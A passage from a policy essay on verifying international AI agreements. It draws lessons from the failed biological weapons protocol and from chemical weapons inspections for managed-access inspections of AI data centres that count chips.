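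The industry's objections still weakened the protocol. The final draft banned sampling during ordinary visits and let the host government control access, as American companies and officials had wanted. These concessions made cheating harder to detect, and the United States then rejected the protocol partly on the grounds that it would be ineffective. Lobbying and suspicion of rivals both led to demands for less access, so they reinforced each other.

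The protocol might have failed even if the United States had not rejected it. Only the United States opposed the draft outright, according to Brugger's *U.S. Presents Alternatives to BWC Protocol at Review Conference*, but China, Iran, Pakistan and others had serious objections. Some governments also wanted Western countries to give up their export controls in return. The industry did not stay opposed, and more than a dozen of its senior scientists and managers later helped CSIS plan trial inspections of biological plants.

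### Managed access in a data centre

AI companies' secrets are more like a drug company's than a chemical company's. A spy who learns a chemical reactor's temperature still has to build a factory, but a stolen microbe can reproduce, and anyone with enough chips can run a stolen copy of a model's weights. Training methods are even easier to steal, because an engineer can remember them. Anthropic already removes evidence from outside evaluators' reports to protect such methods, even though those evaluators don't work for a foreign government.

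An inspector might also be a rival's agent. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets governments reject individual inspectors in advance, and a country that requests a challenge inspection can't put its own inspectors on the team. Senator Joe Biden, defending the treaty in 1997, admitted that such a country could still make a secret deal with another country that had an inspector on the team. The same rules could stop China and the United States from sending inspectors into each other's data centres, but each government would then have to trust reports by inspectors from other countries.

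Military use may be a greater obstacle than trade secrets. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud computing to the Pentagon, so even if the companies agreed to inspections, defence officials might refuse, as they did over some chemical sites in the early 1990s. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) leaves open the option of treating AI data centres as military facilities. Companies could move military work into separate buildings before inspections began, but a government could then hide a forbidden training run there.

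Under the most practical proposals, inspectors would examine the chips but not what is stored on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors count the chips in a data centre by their unique identifiers, and that both sides jointly monitor the entrances so that nobody can secretly remove any. It estimates that the counting could be ready within a year and the monitoring within two.

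With managed access, the company might begin a visit by giving inspectors a floor plan and a list of chips. Staff would switch off screens and cover any cabling whose layout was secret. The inspectors would leave their phones outside, choose racks at random and watch an employee scan the identifiers, without connecting anything to the machines. They could also compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, a nuclear inspection method that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends borrowing. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a precedent for such restrictions, in which American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles through a soft cover that hid their design.

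Inspectors on such a visit would count the chips without learning what they were computing. Managed access is therefore better for verifying limits on the size of data centres than on the computations they run.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites the drug industry's lobbying as a reason to inspect only the largest groups of chips and to design the inspections to protect trade secrets. The size limit would spare small companies, as the chemical treaty's thresholds did. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would add challenge inspections of sites suspected of exceeding a limit on compute. Governments would then have to decide whether a council must vote to start an inspection or to stop one, a question on which PhRMA's position differed from the chemical treaty's rules.

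AI companies could start trial inspections before any treaty exists, as the CMA did. Bailey's mock inspection was useful because it revealed a leak that managed access would have missed. In a data centre trial, the companies should likewise include people who know what is worth stealing, and ask them afterwards how much they learned.
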